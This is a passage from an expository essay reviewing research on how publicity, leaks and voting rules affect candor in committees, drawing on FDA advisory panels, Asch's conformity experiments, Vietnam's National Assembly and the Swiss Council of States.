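Many committees only advise a decision-maker. Their members may hold back information because they expect her to use it in a way they dislike, even if they aren't concerned about their careers. Ronen Gradwohl and Timothy Feddersen (2018) argue in *Persuasion and Transparency* that a committee can lose its ability to tell a decision-maker anything useful if she can see what each member contributed and her preferences differ enough from theirs.

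A simple example shows how advisers can stop being honest. Three advisers study a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's evidence is right three times in four. The advisers want to go ahead if the project is more likely good than bad. The more cautious decision-maker wants to be at least 80 percent sure that it is good.

If the advisers meet privately and send a single recommendation, they recommend the project whenever at least two of them have favorable evidence. A project they recommend is good 84 percent of the time, so the decision-maker accepts it. If she instead sees each adviser's report, two favorable reports out of three make the project only 75 percent likely to be good, so she will insist on all three. An adviser with unfavorable evidence then reasons that her report matters only if the other two are favorable, in which case she would want the project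 to go ahead. So she reports favorable evidence that she doesn't have. The decision-maker can no longer assume that any report is truthful, and may learn less than she would have from the single recommendation.

The decision-maker would be best off with three honest reports, but demanding to see the reports won't make them honest. This argument applies only when she and her advisers want different things. If the advisers were as cautious as she is, they would have no reason to mislead her.

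### The threat of a leak

A closed meeting stays secret only if everyone who attends keeps it secret. In *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, Fehrler and Hahn (2020) tested what happens when members might leak what was said.

Three advisers considered a project that either of two decision-makers could veto. Two of the advisers and both decision-makers represented groups with opposing interests, and the third adviser was impartial. The project had a 20 percent chance of harming everyone. Otherwise it helped one group more than it hurt the other, and each group was equally likely to benefit. Each adviser had a 50 percent chance of learning the truth. An adviser who learned it could prove it to the other advisers or keep quiet, but could not lie. The advisers then voted on a recommendation.

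Under secrecy, the decision-makers learned only the recommendation. Under openness, they also learned what the advisers had revealed and how each had voted. In the third condition, the meeting was secret, but afterwards any adviser could anonymously pass information to the decision-makers. After a leak, the leaker lost 2 points and each of the other advisers lost 1, to represent lost prestige. Each condition had 90 participants.

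A decision-maker vetoes the project if he knows that his group will lose from it, so an adviser who favors the project wants to keep its details from the decision-makers. If leaks are possible, she also has to keep the details from her fellow advisers, since one of them may represent the losing group. The possibility of a leak can therefore do damage even if no leak occurs, because it makes advisers hold back inside the room. The model predicts that they will hold back so much that possible leaks and open deliberation lead to the same results.

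The table lists the five predictions. In cells with two figures, the top one is for projects with large net gains (winners gain 15 points and losers lose 5) and the bottom one is for projects with small net gains (winners gain 12 and losers lose 10).

| Prediction | Secrecy | Possible leaks | Openness | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers share knowledge of beneficial projects most often under secrecy, and equally often under the other two rules | 68% | 53% | 52% | Yes |
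| Once advisers have shared it, decision-makers adopt the project under secrecy but not under the other two rules | 53% | 19% | 6% | Yes, but less sharply |
| Decision-makers adopt the most projects under secrecy | 59%<br>38% | 29%<br>22% | 18%<br>9% | Yes |
| Possible leaks and openness lead to the same adoption rates and the same welfare | | 29%<br>22% | 18%<br>9% | For welfare, but not for adoption |
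| Welfare is usually highest under secrecy | 4.49<br>0.44 | 1.74<br>0.07 | 1.29<br>−0.25 | Yes for large gains, no clear difference for small ones |

The threat of a leak reduced candor among the advisers as much as openness did. It harmed decisions somewhat less, because more good projects survived, but it still removed most of the benefit of secrecy. For projects with large gains, welfare fell by 2.75 points when leaks were possible and by 3.20 under openness.

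Those figures leave out the cost of leaks to advisers. The model predicts that advisers will say so little that nobody needs to leak, but the students kept sharing information, and somebody leaked in almost half the rounds. Including the costs lowers welfare under possible leaks to 0.19 for large gains and −1.61 for small ones, which is lower than under openness. Fehrler and Hahn leave these costs out of their main comparison because only the committee bears them. They also chose the size of the costs, so whether secrecy with possible leaks ranks below openness depends partly on that choice. In *How Do Leaks Affect Political Decisions?*, a blog post on the experiment, they argue that people should take the danger of leaks more seriously, particularly now that technology makes it easy to release large amounts of data anonymously.

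When leaking would have stopped a project that would hurt their own group, advisers leaked only 60 percent of the time. Confidentiality held in the other 40 percent of these cases, although the only penalty for leaking was its small cost. Perhaps that cost put advisers off, or they were reluctant to block a project that was good overall.

Attribution can also lead listeners to judge advice by the loyalty of the person giving it, and so to ignore good advice. In the condition with openness, when the advisers had revealed nothing and the decision-makers had only the votes to go on, each decision-maker followed the adviser from his own group and ignored the other two. The impartial adviser's vote was informative, but it had no measurable effect on the decisions.

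"Welfare" here means the total across all groups. Secrecy raised it partly by letting advisers get projects past a representative who would have vetoed them if he had known his group would lose. Someone who thinks the losing group was entitled to know would not count this as a success for closed meetings.

### Students, small sums and real experts

The participants in these experiments were students guessing the color of a jar, so whether professionals with careers to consider would behave the same way remains open. The students in Zurich earned an average of 47 francs for about two hours, on top of a 10-franc fee for showing up, which is about what a student job there pays.

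Laboratory experiments may understate the harm to candor. Students were more honest than their incentives warranted, and they became less so as they learned how the game worked. In Fehrler and Hughes's public condition, the share of members admitting that they were poorly informed fell from 12.9 percent in the first ten rounds to 6.8 percent in the last ten. In Fehrler and Hahn's open condition, advisers who would gain from a project were 17 percentage points less likely to share what they knew about it in the second half than in the first. The differences between public and secret voting in Mattozzi and Nakaguma's experiment also grew over time. Experts who have spent years on committees have had much longer to learn how candor can hurt them. But Warsh saw newcomers to the Fed become less cautious with time, possibly because experience also brings security.

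Real audiences may judge speakers less predictably than the theory assumes. Mattozzi and Nakaguma cite newer work by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, who paid some participants to judge the ability of others. The ratings were so erratic that participants had considerably less incentive to impress the judges. If journalists, employers and politicians judge experts as erratically, career concerns will affect real meetings less than a model with perfectly rational observers implies. But speakers respond to what they think the audience will conclude, so they may be cautious even if the audience is not paying close attention.

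The laboratory observers also learned the true answer within minutes, while the public may wait years or never find out. By Prat's argument, that makes publishing real advice riskier, so the experiments may make publicity look better than it is.

A bigger problem with using these results to argue against publicity is that the experiments leave out its main benefit, which is that it can lead people to become better informed. The experimenters handed out the information, so nobody could learn more by working harder, as newcomers to the FOMC may have done. The experiments can therefore show only that an audience makes people share less of what they already know.

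The field evidence matches the laboratory results on one point. Newcomers at the Fed withdrew partly by asking fewer questions, and asking a question often means admitting that you don't know something. Hiding ignorance is also the most consistent effect of publicity in the laboratory, where the students had much less to lose.

The students also typed their messages to strangers whose names they never learned. None had to contradict a famous colleague or a future employer, so the kind of pressure that kept Schlesinger quiet about the Bay of Pigs could hardly arise, even in the secret condition. Secrecy probably looks better in these experiments than it would among members who know one another.

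## Drug advisory panels and conformity inside the room

A non-attribution rule hides speakers' names from outsiders but not from the other people in the room. It will therefore do little for candor if people hold back mainly because of their colleagues, as Schlesinger did over the Bay of Pigs. Researchers can study this pressure separately from publicity in the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2007 the FDA stopped panelists from seeing one another's votes before casting their own, but it kept publishing every vote by name.

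### How the panels vote

The FDA decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. When a product is controversial or the evidence on it is unclear, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a standard committee of 11 members who serve for four years, with extra specialists joining for particular meetings. In a day-long meeting in front of an audience, the company and FDA staff present their data, and the members then discuss the FDA's questions and vote yes, no or abstain on some of them. About a month later, the FDA posts a verbatim transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

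The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory panels' advice but usually does. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, reports that the agency followed 82 percent of majority recommendations and 97 percent of unanimous ones.

Until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn around the table, often giving reasons. Since then they have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. After the count, each member states his or her vote for the record and explains it. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call this "secret-public voting" because each vote is secret until everyone has voted and public immediately afterwards.

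The FDA explained that panelists might follow earlier votes, perhaps without noticing, especially in front of "a passionate public". Critics also suspected that this conformity favored drug companies. In February 2005 a 32-member panel had narrowly backed the sale of two painkillers, Bextra and Vioxx, a few months after Merck withdrew Vioxx. The *New York Times* then found that ten of the panelists had financial ties to drug companies.

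The FDA rejected secret ballots in a single sentence, saying that the public should be able to identify each opinion with the expert who held it. Urfalino and Costa suggest further reasons, using a distinction from Bentham. A secret ballot protects a researcher who fears that a company will stop funding her if she votes against its drug. It doesn't help with a researcher who owns shares in the company, because she gains from approval whether or not anyone knows how she voted, and secrecy would hide her bias. The FDA and its critics both worried mainly about this second kind of interest. A secret ballot also can't hide how people voted when the result is unanimous, as it was in nearly half of the votes.

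### Telling herding from agreement

Herding is a form of conformity in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own information. Suppose a drug is equally likely to deserve approval or not, and each panelist's reading of the data is right four times in five. The first two panelists vote yes, but the third reads the data as unfavorable. If she takes each yes vote as a favorable reading, the odds are four to one that the drug deserves approval, so she votes yes too. The vote count doesn't show her doubt, and the fourth panelist may mistake her vote for a third favorable reading.

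Experts who have studied the same trial often agree even without seeing each other's votes, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove herding. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) tried to distinguish herding from independent agreement using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 percent when they voted simultaneously.

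The simultaneous votes show how often panelists agree when they can't see one another's choices. For the older votes, Newham and Midjord also used the order in which panelists voted. If panelists respond only to the evidence, four no votes on a panel of twelve could fall anywhere in the order. If they follow one another, later votes should lean toward whichever side is ahead. The seating plan set the order, which was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular members.

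Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Panelists did so in about 9 percent of sequential votes, or roughly one vote per question on a panel of twelve. In simulations of questions that could go either way, this much herding raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9 to 25 percent.

An estimated 55 percent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 percent of regular members, although both figures are imprecise. People at their first meeting were also more likely to vote with the majority so far, and everyone at a one-off meeting is attending for the first time.

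The simultaneous votes are all more recent than the sequential ones, so other changes at the FDA could explain part of the difference in unanimity. The order of the sequential votes is safer evidence, but it can't distinguish imitation from persuasion, because panelists often gave reasons as they voted. Urfalino and Costa found 15 cases in the sequential votes in which a member openly switched votes. Ten came in a single revote on Bextra. The other five followed comments by earlier voters or a reopened discussion, so those members may have been persuaded by a good argument. Transcripts can't show how many others silently changed their minds before their turn.

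*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* reports that on the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices, from 1997 to 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, the opposite of what simple herding predicts. The study excludes unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. The pattern also appeared in meetings where members voted simultaneously, which suggests that speaking order can matter before anyone votes.

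### Whether the discussion changed too

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. A panelist who expects to see her colleagues' votes before casting her own can wait for them instead of asking what her colleagues think. When she has to vote without seeing theirs, she has more reason to ask for their views during the discussion.

To test this, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words from each meeting were spread. Discussions were broader after the change. Members spoke for more equal amounts of time, and the share of questions that named a fellow panelist rose from 8 to 10 percent. After adjusting for differences between meetings, the estimated chance of a unanimous vote fell from 45 to 32 percent, and the broader discussion accounted for about half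 of that fall.

The advice may also have improved. Of the drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from before the change later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 from after it. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label, 14 of 43 from before the change later needed one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. These differences did not come from panels rejecting more drugs, since they recommended 67 percent before the change and 72 percent after it.

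Eleven withdrawals are too few for a reliable comparison. The fall in later warnings is statistically significant, even allowing for the shorter time that newer drugs had been on sale. But the FDA also put boxed warnings on 53 percent of these drugs at approval after the change, up from 39 percent, so it had fewer left to add later. Livelier panels may have spotted the risks sooner, or the agency may have become more cautious after Vioxx. All the panels switched at once, so the researchers had no comparison group to tell these explanations apart.

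The public could see the discussions and the named votes throughout, so a change in publicity can't explain why panels became less unanimous. If the new voting rule caused the drop in unanimity, part of the earlier agreement came from panelists observing one another.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested this pressure with a question that had an obvious answer. A participant in a group had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with them in 37 percent of those rounds. People who answered without group pressure made almost no mistakes.

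Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 such experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. Conformity averaged 29 percent, and 25 percent in studies that copied Asch's procedure exactly. Conformity had fallen in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries that place more value on the group. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader ran a close replication in 2023, which FORRT's *Conformity* describes. Their 210 participants conformed 33 percent of the time, and 25 percent when they earned money for correct answers.

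These rates are a poor guide to how often an expert will suppress a considered view, because Asch's participants faced a group that was unanimous and plainly wrong, which rarely happens in a real meeting. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) reports that conformity more or less disappears when the majority is not unanimous.

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may want to avoid the group's disapproval, or they may take the others' answers as evidence about what is true. Anonymity should weaken the first motive but not the second. Deutsch and Gerard found that participants conformed less when they answered anonymously from separate booths than when they sat face to face, but some conformity remained.

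Later studies found even less benefit from anonymity. In 14 of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected, the rest of the group never learned the participant's answer, and this made no significant difference to conformity. Bond's later analysis of 125 experiments found broadly similar conformity in public and private answers. However, both analyses mostly compare different studies, and only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers. Insko and colleagues compared the two conditions directly and found that a larger group had more influence when answers were public. Anonymity may therefore help somewhat, but participants in all these studies could still see what the others had answered.

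The arrangements in this table differ in what they hide, and from whom.

| Arrangement | Can she see others' answers before giving hers? | Does the room learn her answer? | Do outsiders learn her answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA panel before 2007 | Yes, unless she votes first | Yes | Yes, with her name |
| FDA panel since 2007 | No | Yes, after the count | Yes, with her name |
| Asch's experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
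| Asch's experiment with private answers | Yes | No | No |
| Discussion under a non-attribution rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, without her name |
| Private poll before discussion | No | Only the totals | Only if someone publishes the totals |

A non-attribution rule can reduce career concerns about an outside audience, and in the laboratory such concerns made students hide their ignorance. But a junior participant still hears the senior people first and answers in front of them, much as FOMC members responded in front of Greenspan after he made his proposal.

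### Asking people privately before they talk

An organizer can reduce pressure inside the room by collecting everyone's views privately and simultaneously before the discussion, so that nobody can follow anyone else's answer. If the organizer then shows the group the results without names, a participant with an unpopular view can see whether anyone shares it. If someone does, she may be more willing to speak, because people conform much less when the rest of the group isn't unanimous.

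The FDA's experience supports simultaneous voting but not collecting members' views before discussion, because its panels vote after they have talked. The support for asking first comes from the laboratory, where Deutsch and Gerard found that participants conformed less if they had written down their own answer before learning the others'. Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, likewise lists the lack of a prior commitment to a view among the conditions that make people conform.

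However, someone who has committed to an answer in writing may also resist a good argument against it, as Madison feared people would after taking a position in public. The FDA wants its panelists to arrive undecided for a similar reason, and it regards a settled opinion as a possible bias. An anonymous poll should do less harm than a public statement, because nobody else can accuse a participant of inconsistency.

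A poll also cannot replace discussion. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), a study of FDA panels, finds that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. A tally can hide disagreements about what the question means. In 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, but four of the yes votes came with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Urfalino and Costa point out that without those four the vote would have been 13 to 15. After the FDA separated voting from commenting, abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 percent of votes, perhaps because people who would have given a conditional yes abstained instead.

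A finer voting scale would help by showing how strongly panelists hold their views. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered having FDA panelists vote on a scale such as one to nine. The committee was intrigued but thought the idea too novel and formalistic to recommend, and it preferred a yes-or-no vote that forced members to make up their minds.

FDA officials have since disagreed about the value of panel votes. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, wanted to replace what he called "gladiator votes" with more discussion, but Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes an opioid panel that showed how hard it is to do without a vote. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that by February 2024 other officials were defending votes because they make the panel's view clear. The FDA still convened panels on some drugs in 2025, but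 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug center, said that year that the agency wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs.

Votes and polls don't make people explain themselves. Even when the FDA asks for explanations, many panelists give none, and those who do usually mention a single point without saying why it outweighs the others. A private poll might show that three of twelve participants expect a project to fail. To learn why, the organizer has to ask, and the three must then decide whether to identify themselves to the other nine.

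## A randomised trial of publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly

In 2010, three political scientists gave some randomly chosen members of Vietnam's National Assembly a bigger outside audience and changed nothing inside the room. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports the results. The FDA, by contrast, changed what its panelists could see of one another and kept the outside audience the same. Researchers who study the Fed or the FDA have to ask what else changed at the same time. Random selection removes most of that worry, because the members who were chosen and those who weren't lived through the same events.

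### Questioning ministers in a one-party state

The assembly had 493 delegates, elected in 2007 from Vietnam's 63 provinces. Voters had some choice, with 1.5 to 2 candidates per seat, but the Communist Party controlled who stood. Central institutions in Hanoi nominated about 150 of the delegates. Provincial election boards, which answer to the party's provincial committees, chose the rest and decided who would run against whom.

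The assembly met twice a year for about a month. Delegates spent most of that time debating draft laws, which was safe. One delegate pointed out, for example, that a food safety bill split inspections among five ministries. Near the end of each session, delegates had two days to question ministers, which could be dangerous for everyone involved. A transport minister had resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. In June 2010, delegates asked an average of 0.37 questions each. Those who asked any averaged nearly four, so only about one in ten took part.

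The assembly's sessions were already public before the experiment. Its rules, as listed by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, require it to meet in public unless it decides to close a session. Television had shown parts of the sessions since the mid-1990s, and the assembly put transcripts on its website. But the news showed only highlights, officials told journalists every week which stories to avoid, and the transcripts ran to two hundred pages or more. Malesky and colleagues, with several assistants, needed over a month to work out what each delegate had said. The experiment therefore made it easy to find out who had said what in a meeting that was already open.

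### The profiles

The researchers worked with VietnamNet, the country's most widely read outlet for political news. They left out members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, and randomly selected 144 of the remaining 462 delegates. They balanced the selection so that the selected delegates and the rest were similar in how many Hanoi had nominated, how many served full-time, how many were past retirement age, and how many questions they had asked before.

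From January to May 2010, VietnamNet introduced two of the chosen delegates a day on its politics page and gave each one a personal page with photographs and background. It offered all of them an interview, and 59 accepted. Just before the June session, it hand-delivered a letter to tell each delegate that many people were following the page and that VietnamNet would publish what the delegate said.

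During the session, VietnamNet posted each profiled delegate's remarks every day, with a scorecard. The scorecard counted the delegate's speeches and questions, and showed how many questions criticized the government and how many concerned the delegate's own province or constituents. It also compared these totals with those of the highest, average and lowest delegates. The column drew more than 1.3 million page views, and the average profiled delegate's pages drew about 6,300.

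### Questions, criticism and internet access

On average, the profiles had no statistically detectable effect. Relative to the other delegates, profiled delegates increased their questions by 0.016 each from the previous session, and the critical share of their questions rose by 0.9 percentage points. But the experiment could have missed a large change in the number of questions in either direction, because that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.29 either way and delegates without profiles asked only about a third of a question each.

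Malesky and colleagues then asked whether the effect depended on how many people could read the profiles. They used the number of internet subscriptions per 100 residents in each delegate's province in 2009, which ranged from 0.22 in rural Thai Binh to 8.63 in Hanoi. By their estimate, the effect of a profile on the number of questions, compared with the previous session, was:

$$\text{effect} = 0.271 - 0.179 \times \text{subscriptions per 100 residents}$$

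The table gives the results of this formula, and of the equivalent formulas for the study's other measures, for a poorly connected province, an average province and the two big cities. Delegates who asked nothing count as zero in the critical share.

| Estimated effect of a profile | Thai Binh (0.22) | Average (1.3) | Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City (about 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, compared with the previous session | +0.23 | +0.04 | −1.16 |
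| Questions, compared with the average of five earlier sessions | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Critical share, compared with the previous session | +2.4 points | +0.4 points | −12.1 points |
| Critical share, compared with the average of five earlier sessions | +0.8 points | 0 points | −5.0 points |
| Speeches in debates on draft laws | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.63 |

In the big cities, profiled delegates asked about one question fewer than delegates without profiles, after adjusting for each delegate's earlier behaviour. They spoke more often than the others in debates on draft laws, where they did not risk embarrassing a minister. That estimate comes from a single session because there were no earlier transcripts of those debates.

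The falls in questions and criticism in the big cities shrink by more than half when measured against five earlier sessions instead of one. Malesky and colleagues put this smaller fall in questions at about 0.6, but their published coefficients give 0.44. The five-session figures are probably more reliable, because a single session is a noisy baseline when so few delegates speak.

Part of the gap also came from delegates without profiles. In a working paper with the same title, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2011) show that these delegates asked more questions in better-connected provinces, while profiled delegates asked fewer. The share of questions that were critical rose with internet access in both groups, but more slowly among profiled delegates. So profiled delegates seemed to go quiet partly because they did not join in when colleagues from similar places became more outspoken.

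### Why delegates might go quiet

Malesky and colleagues attribute the pattern to the role of a legislature in a one-party state. Leaders let delegates complain in order to learn where discontent is growing and to give potential opponents a say. They can tolerate the complaints as long as the public does not see them as a sign of division among the leaders. A delegate's career depends on the leadership, so once many people in his province can read his questions, he has reason to ask fewer. He can still show effort by commenting on draft laws.

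In this account, delegates worry that seeming disloyal will hurt their careers, whereas in most of the models behind the Fed studies, members want to seem competent. Outsiders could learn how loyal their delegate was, but the party's leaders would be the ones to act on it.

Some delegates remained outspoken despite the publicity. In the same session, the assembly voted down a $56 billion high-speed railway proposed by the prime minister. It had never before rejected a measure from the prime minister or the president. One delegate drew thousands of readers to his page by mocking the argument that clever countries have fast trains.

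### Who kept their seats

Malesky and colleagues used the next election, in May 2011, to look for the party's reaction. Only about 36 percent of delegates stood again. Profiled delegates were 9.5 percentage points less likely to do so, and overall about 10 points less likely to keep their seats.

This is the most direct evidence that an audience can do harm, because it compares everyone in the lottery and doesn't depend on internet access. The evidence is not very strong, since the fall in renomination is only 1.8 times its standard error. By chance, the profiled group had also won slightly smaller majorities in 2007 and included more women, although Malesky and colleagues say their conclusions held when they adjusted for such differences.

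The party's decisions seem a more likely cause than the voters' choices. Districts with profiled delegates had about the same turnout and share of spoiled ballots as other districts, and a large survey by the United Nations Development Programme found that their residents had no more confidence in the assembly.

The evidence that the party punished candor is weaker. Asking more questions did not significantly change a profiled delegate's chance of renomination, so keeping quiet apparently did not protect them. Among those who stood again, each question was associated with a 3-point higher chance of being placed in one of the hardest districts and a roughly 4-point lower chance of promotion to a senior post, from a baseline of 22 percent. Among winning candidates, each question was associated with 4.8 more points of the vote for those without profiles and about 1 point less for those with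 them.

These comparisons involve very few people. Roughly 40 profiled delegates stood again, and if they spoke at the usual rate, only about four of them asked a question in June 2010. The party had already decided which delegates to keep, so the 40 were not a random group. Malesky and colleagues ran 36 regressions on the election results, so a few would probably look significant by chance. They describe this evidence as tentative, which seems right.

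### How much depends on a few delegates

Malesky and colleagues say in the working paper that internet access "was not considered in the randomization exercise". Chance still decided which of Hanoi's delegates got a profile, so comparing those with and without one is fair if there are enough delegates. But Hanoi and Thai Binh differ in many ways besides internet access, and any of these could explain why profiles had different effects in the two places.

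Malesky and colleagues suggest one such explanation. The party secretaries of Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City sit on the Politburo, and leaders of well-connected provinces have better prospects of promotion, so these leaders may have pressed their delegates harder to keep quiet. The researchers could not test this with their data. When they replaced internet access with provincial income or money from the central government, they found no similar pattern.

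The published article also added hypotheses. The working paper had two competing ones, that publicity improves delegates' performance and that it makes them conform. The published article had five, including that delegates would put more effort into harmless debates. The extra hypotheses fit the theory well, but predictions that appear after researchers have seen some of the results deserve less weight than those made beforehand.

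A more serious problem is that few delegates came from provinces with more than 2.5 subscriptions per 100 residents, which is about where the estimated effect becomes statistically significant. The downward slope comes from two metropolitan areas. Other researchers reanalyzed the published data and found that removing four of the 461 delegates flattened the slope. They also split the delegates into three groups by internet access, without assuming that the effect changed in a straight line. They found no significant effect in any group, and the estimates fell and then rose across the groups.

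Malesky and colleagues had checked their result by treating provinces above a cutoff as connected and the rest as unconnected, with cutoffs from 4 to 8 subscriptions. The result held, but every cutoff put the same few places in the connected group. They also tried other signs of a larger or more attentive audience, such as the percentage of people who lived in cities and the percentage who were college students. The pattern was similar, though only some estimates were significant. Big cities rank high on these measures too, so this is not much of an independent check.

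The economist James Anderson went further in *Sunshine works* (Anderson 2013), a comment published by the World Bank, arguing that the results, read correctly, predict a benefit from publicity. He was right that the estimated effect is positive where most delegates work. In the formula above, it turns negative only at about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents, and by his calculation more than 80 percent of delegates came from places where it was positive. But he acknowledged that this positive effect is not statistically significant, so it is no better evidence of benefit than the results for the few big-city delegates are of harm.

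A repeat of the experiment would help most. The working paper announced a second round, with about 140 delegates, before the next election, but no results seem to have been published. Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019) ran a different experiment at the assembly's summer 2018 session. They briefed some delegates on the opinions of citizens in their province and others on the opinions of local firms, and did not brief a third group. They then measured how well delegates had prepared and, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, how willing they were to speak in caucuses, debates and questions to ministers. This tested whether better-informed delegates behave differently. It did not change who was watching them, so it can neither confirm nor limit the 2010 finding.

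It is also not known whether delegates who went quiet in 2010 raised their complaints elsewhere. Malesky and colleagues accept that some may have turned to informal talks with colleagues or officials, the equivalent of a pre-meeting. They think such talks would be a poorer substitute because informal access favors delegates who already have connections.

### Who is watching, and what they can do

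The trial suggests that publicity's effect depends on who is watching and what they can do to the speaker. The election results support this better than the delegates' questions do. Voters seem to have made little use of the profiles VietnamNet wrote for them, but profiled delegates lost their places on the ballot, which the party controlled.

The party's leaders didn't need a website to learn what delegates had said to ministers, since the ministers were in the room. If Malesky and colleagues are right, the profiles mattered because they spread criticism that leaders would tolerate in the assembly to people the leaders didn't want to hear it. Similarly, a company might accept an employee's blunt remarks at a private workshop but not in a newspaper. Keeping her name out of public reports could then protect her even if her employer already knows what she said.

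The effect may not be as large in other settings. The party could decide whether a delegate stood again, in which district, and whether he was promoted afterwards. Few speakers elsewhere depend so completely on one organization. In a legislature with competitive elections, voters can reward a member for a question that annoys the leadership. A tenured professor or a central banker with a long term has much less to fear from being quoted.

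## Open and closed meetings in parliaments and town councils

Politicians in competitive democracies answer to their voters and their party, and keeping quiet rarely impresses either. Critics of open meetings therefore worry more about posturing than about silence, because posturing could lead members to refuse deals they would accept in private.

### Bargaining in front of voters

David Stasavage, who studied the FOMC with Meade, modeled this worry in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). In his model, voters send a representative to bargain for them but aren't sure she is on their side, so she has to prove her loyalty as well as get a good deal.

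Suppose she and an opponent are dividing 100 points. The opponent will accept an even split at once. If she demands 70 instead, the opponent gives in 40 percent of the time, bargains her down to an even split 30 percent of the time, and walks out 30 percent of the time, leaving both with nothing. Demanding 70 earns her 43 points on average, so her voters would be better off if she took the 50.

But one representative in five secretly favors the opponent and always proposes the even split. If voters expect loyal representatives to demand 70, anyone who proposes 50 in an open meeting looks disloyal. Behind closed doors, voters see only the result, and an even split may have come from a loyal representative who held out first. They would think a representative 55 percent likely to be loyal after an even split, and 100 percent after a win or a collapse. Demanding 70 instead of 50 thus raises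 her reputation from 0 to 100 percent in public, but only from 55 to 86 percent on average in private. For posturing to be worthwhile in private, she has to care about three times as much about her reputation as she would in public.

Openness also has a benefit in this example, since voters learn exactly which representatives are disloyal. If they suspected most of their representatives, they might accept some failed negotiations to find out which ones were disloyal.

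Stasavage's evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes about whether national assemblies should debate in public, and from the European Union's Council of Ministers, where governments have done much of their bargaining in private. These histories can show that the politicians involved expected posturing, but not how much of it publicity caused.

### Published votes in the Swiss Council of States

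Switzerland provides a better test, because one chamber of its parliament changed its rules while the other did not. The National Council, with 200 members, has published every member's vote since 2007. The Council of States, whose 46 members represent the cantons, voted by show of hands until 2014. Its members had resisted electronic voting because they feared it would harm open discussion and cooperation across party lines. They accepted it after a series of embarrassing counting errors and heavy press coverage. According to the Swiss Parliament, the chamber has since spring 2014 published members' names for votes on entire bills, final votes and votes that need a special majority.

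Votes were already public before the reform, since anyone could watch the session videos and note whose hands went up. Benesch, Bütler and Hofer (2016) did this for *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting*. They could see 86 percent of the votes and worked out most of the others from the published totals. As with the website profiles in Vietnam, the reform made public information much easier to find.

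Both chambers hold their final vote on the same text, usually on the same day, so votes in the National Council show how members would have voted on each bill if the rules had not changed. The FOMC studies had no such comparison group. Benesch and colleagues compared the two chambers on 298 final votes between 2011 and 2015, covering about 68,000 individual decisions. They defined the party line as how most of a party's National Council members voted.

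Before the reform, members of the Council of States broke with their party in about 10 percent of votes. In the version of the study published in 2018, the reform reduced this rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about one member per vote, but that estimate is only 1.7 times its standard error. If the winter session of 2012 is counted as already transparent because the press was watching it so closely, the estimate rises to 2.9 points and is statistically stronger.

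Members standing for re-election became 2.7 points less likely to break with their party, as theories of career concerns predict, while members about to retire did not change their behavior.

Members had to please both voters and parties, and parties seem to have gained more from the reform. Members with safe seats moved 2.5 points further toward the party line than members with insecure seats, the opposite of what we would expect if voters had wanted more party discipline. Two members from the same canton but different parties also became less likely to vote the same way. Benesch and colleagues think party officials quickly learned to use the new records, while the media were slow to pass them on to voters.

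Nearly all the change came from members joining their party in voting no. Only about 1 percent of bills fail at this stage, so a no vote usually doesn't change the outcome but lets a party display its opposition. The effect was strongest in the largest parties at the two ends of the political spectrum, the Social Democrats and the Swiss People's Party. This pattern looks much like posturing, although parties may also have demanded unity for its own sake.

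The reform also changed what people inside the chamber could see. Under the old system, members in the back rows could easily hide their votes, but those in the front rows could not. A large electronic board now shows every member's vote at once. Benesch and colleagues checked whether the seating plan could explain their results and concluded that it could not.

The study covers only votes at the end of the process, so it can't show whether members became less willing to compromise while writing the bills, as the chamber had feared.

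### What changes in the speeches

Researchers have to read the debate itself to find out whether publicity affects it. Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and their colleagues developed a Discourse Quality Index for this purpose and applied it to parliamentary debates in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each speech that makes a demand, coders record how fully the speaker justifies the demand, whether they appeal to the common good or to the interests of a group, whether they treat other people's demands and objections with respect, and whether they offer a compromise.

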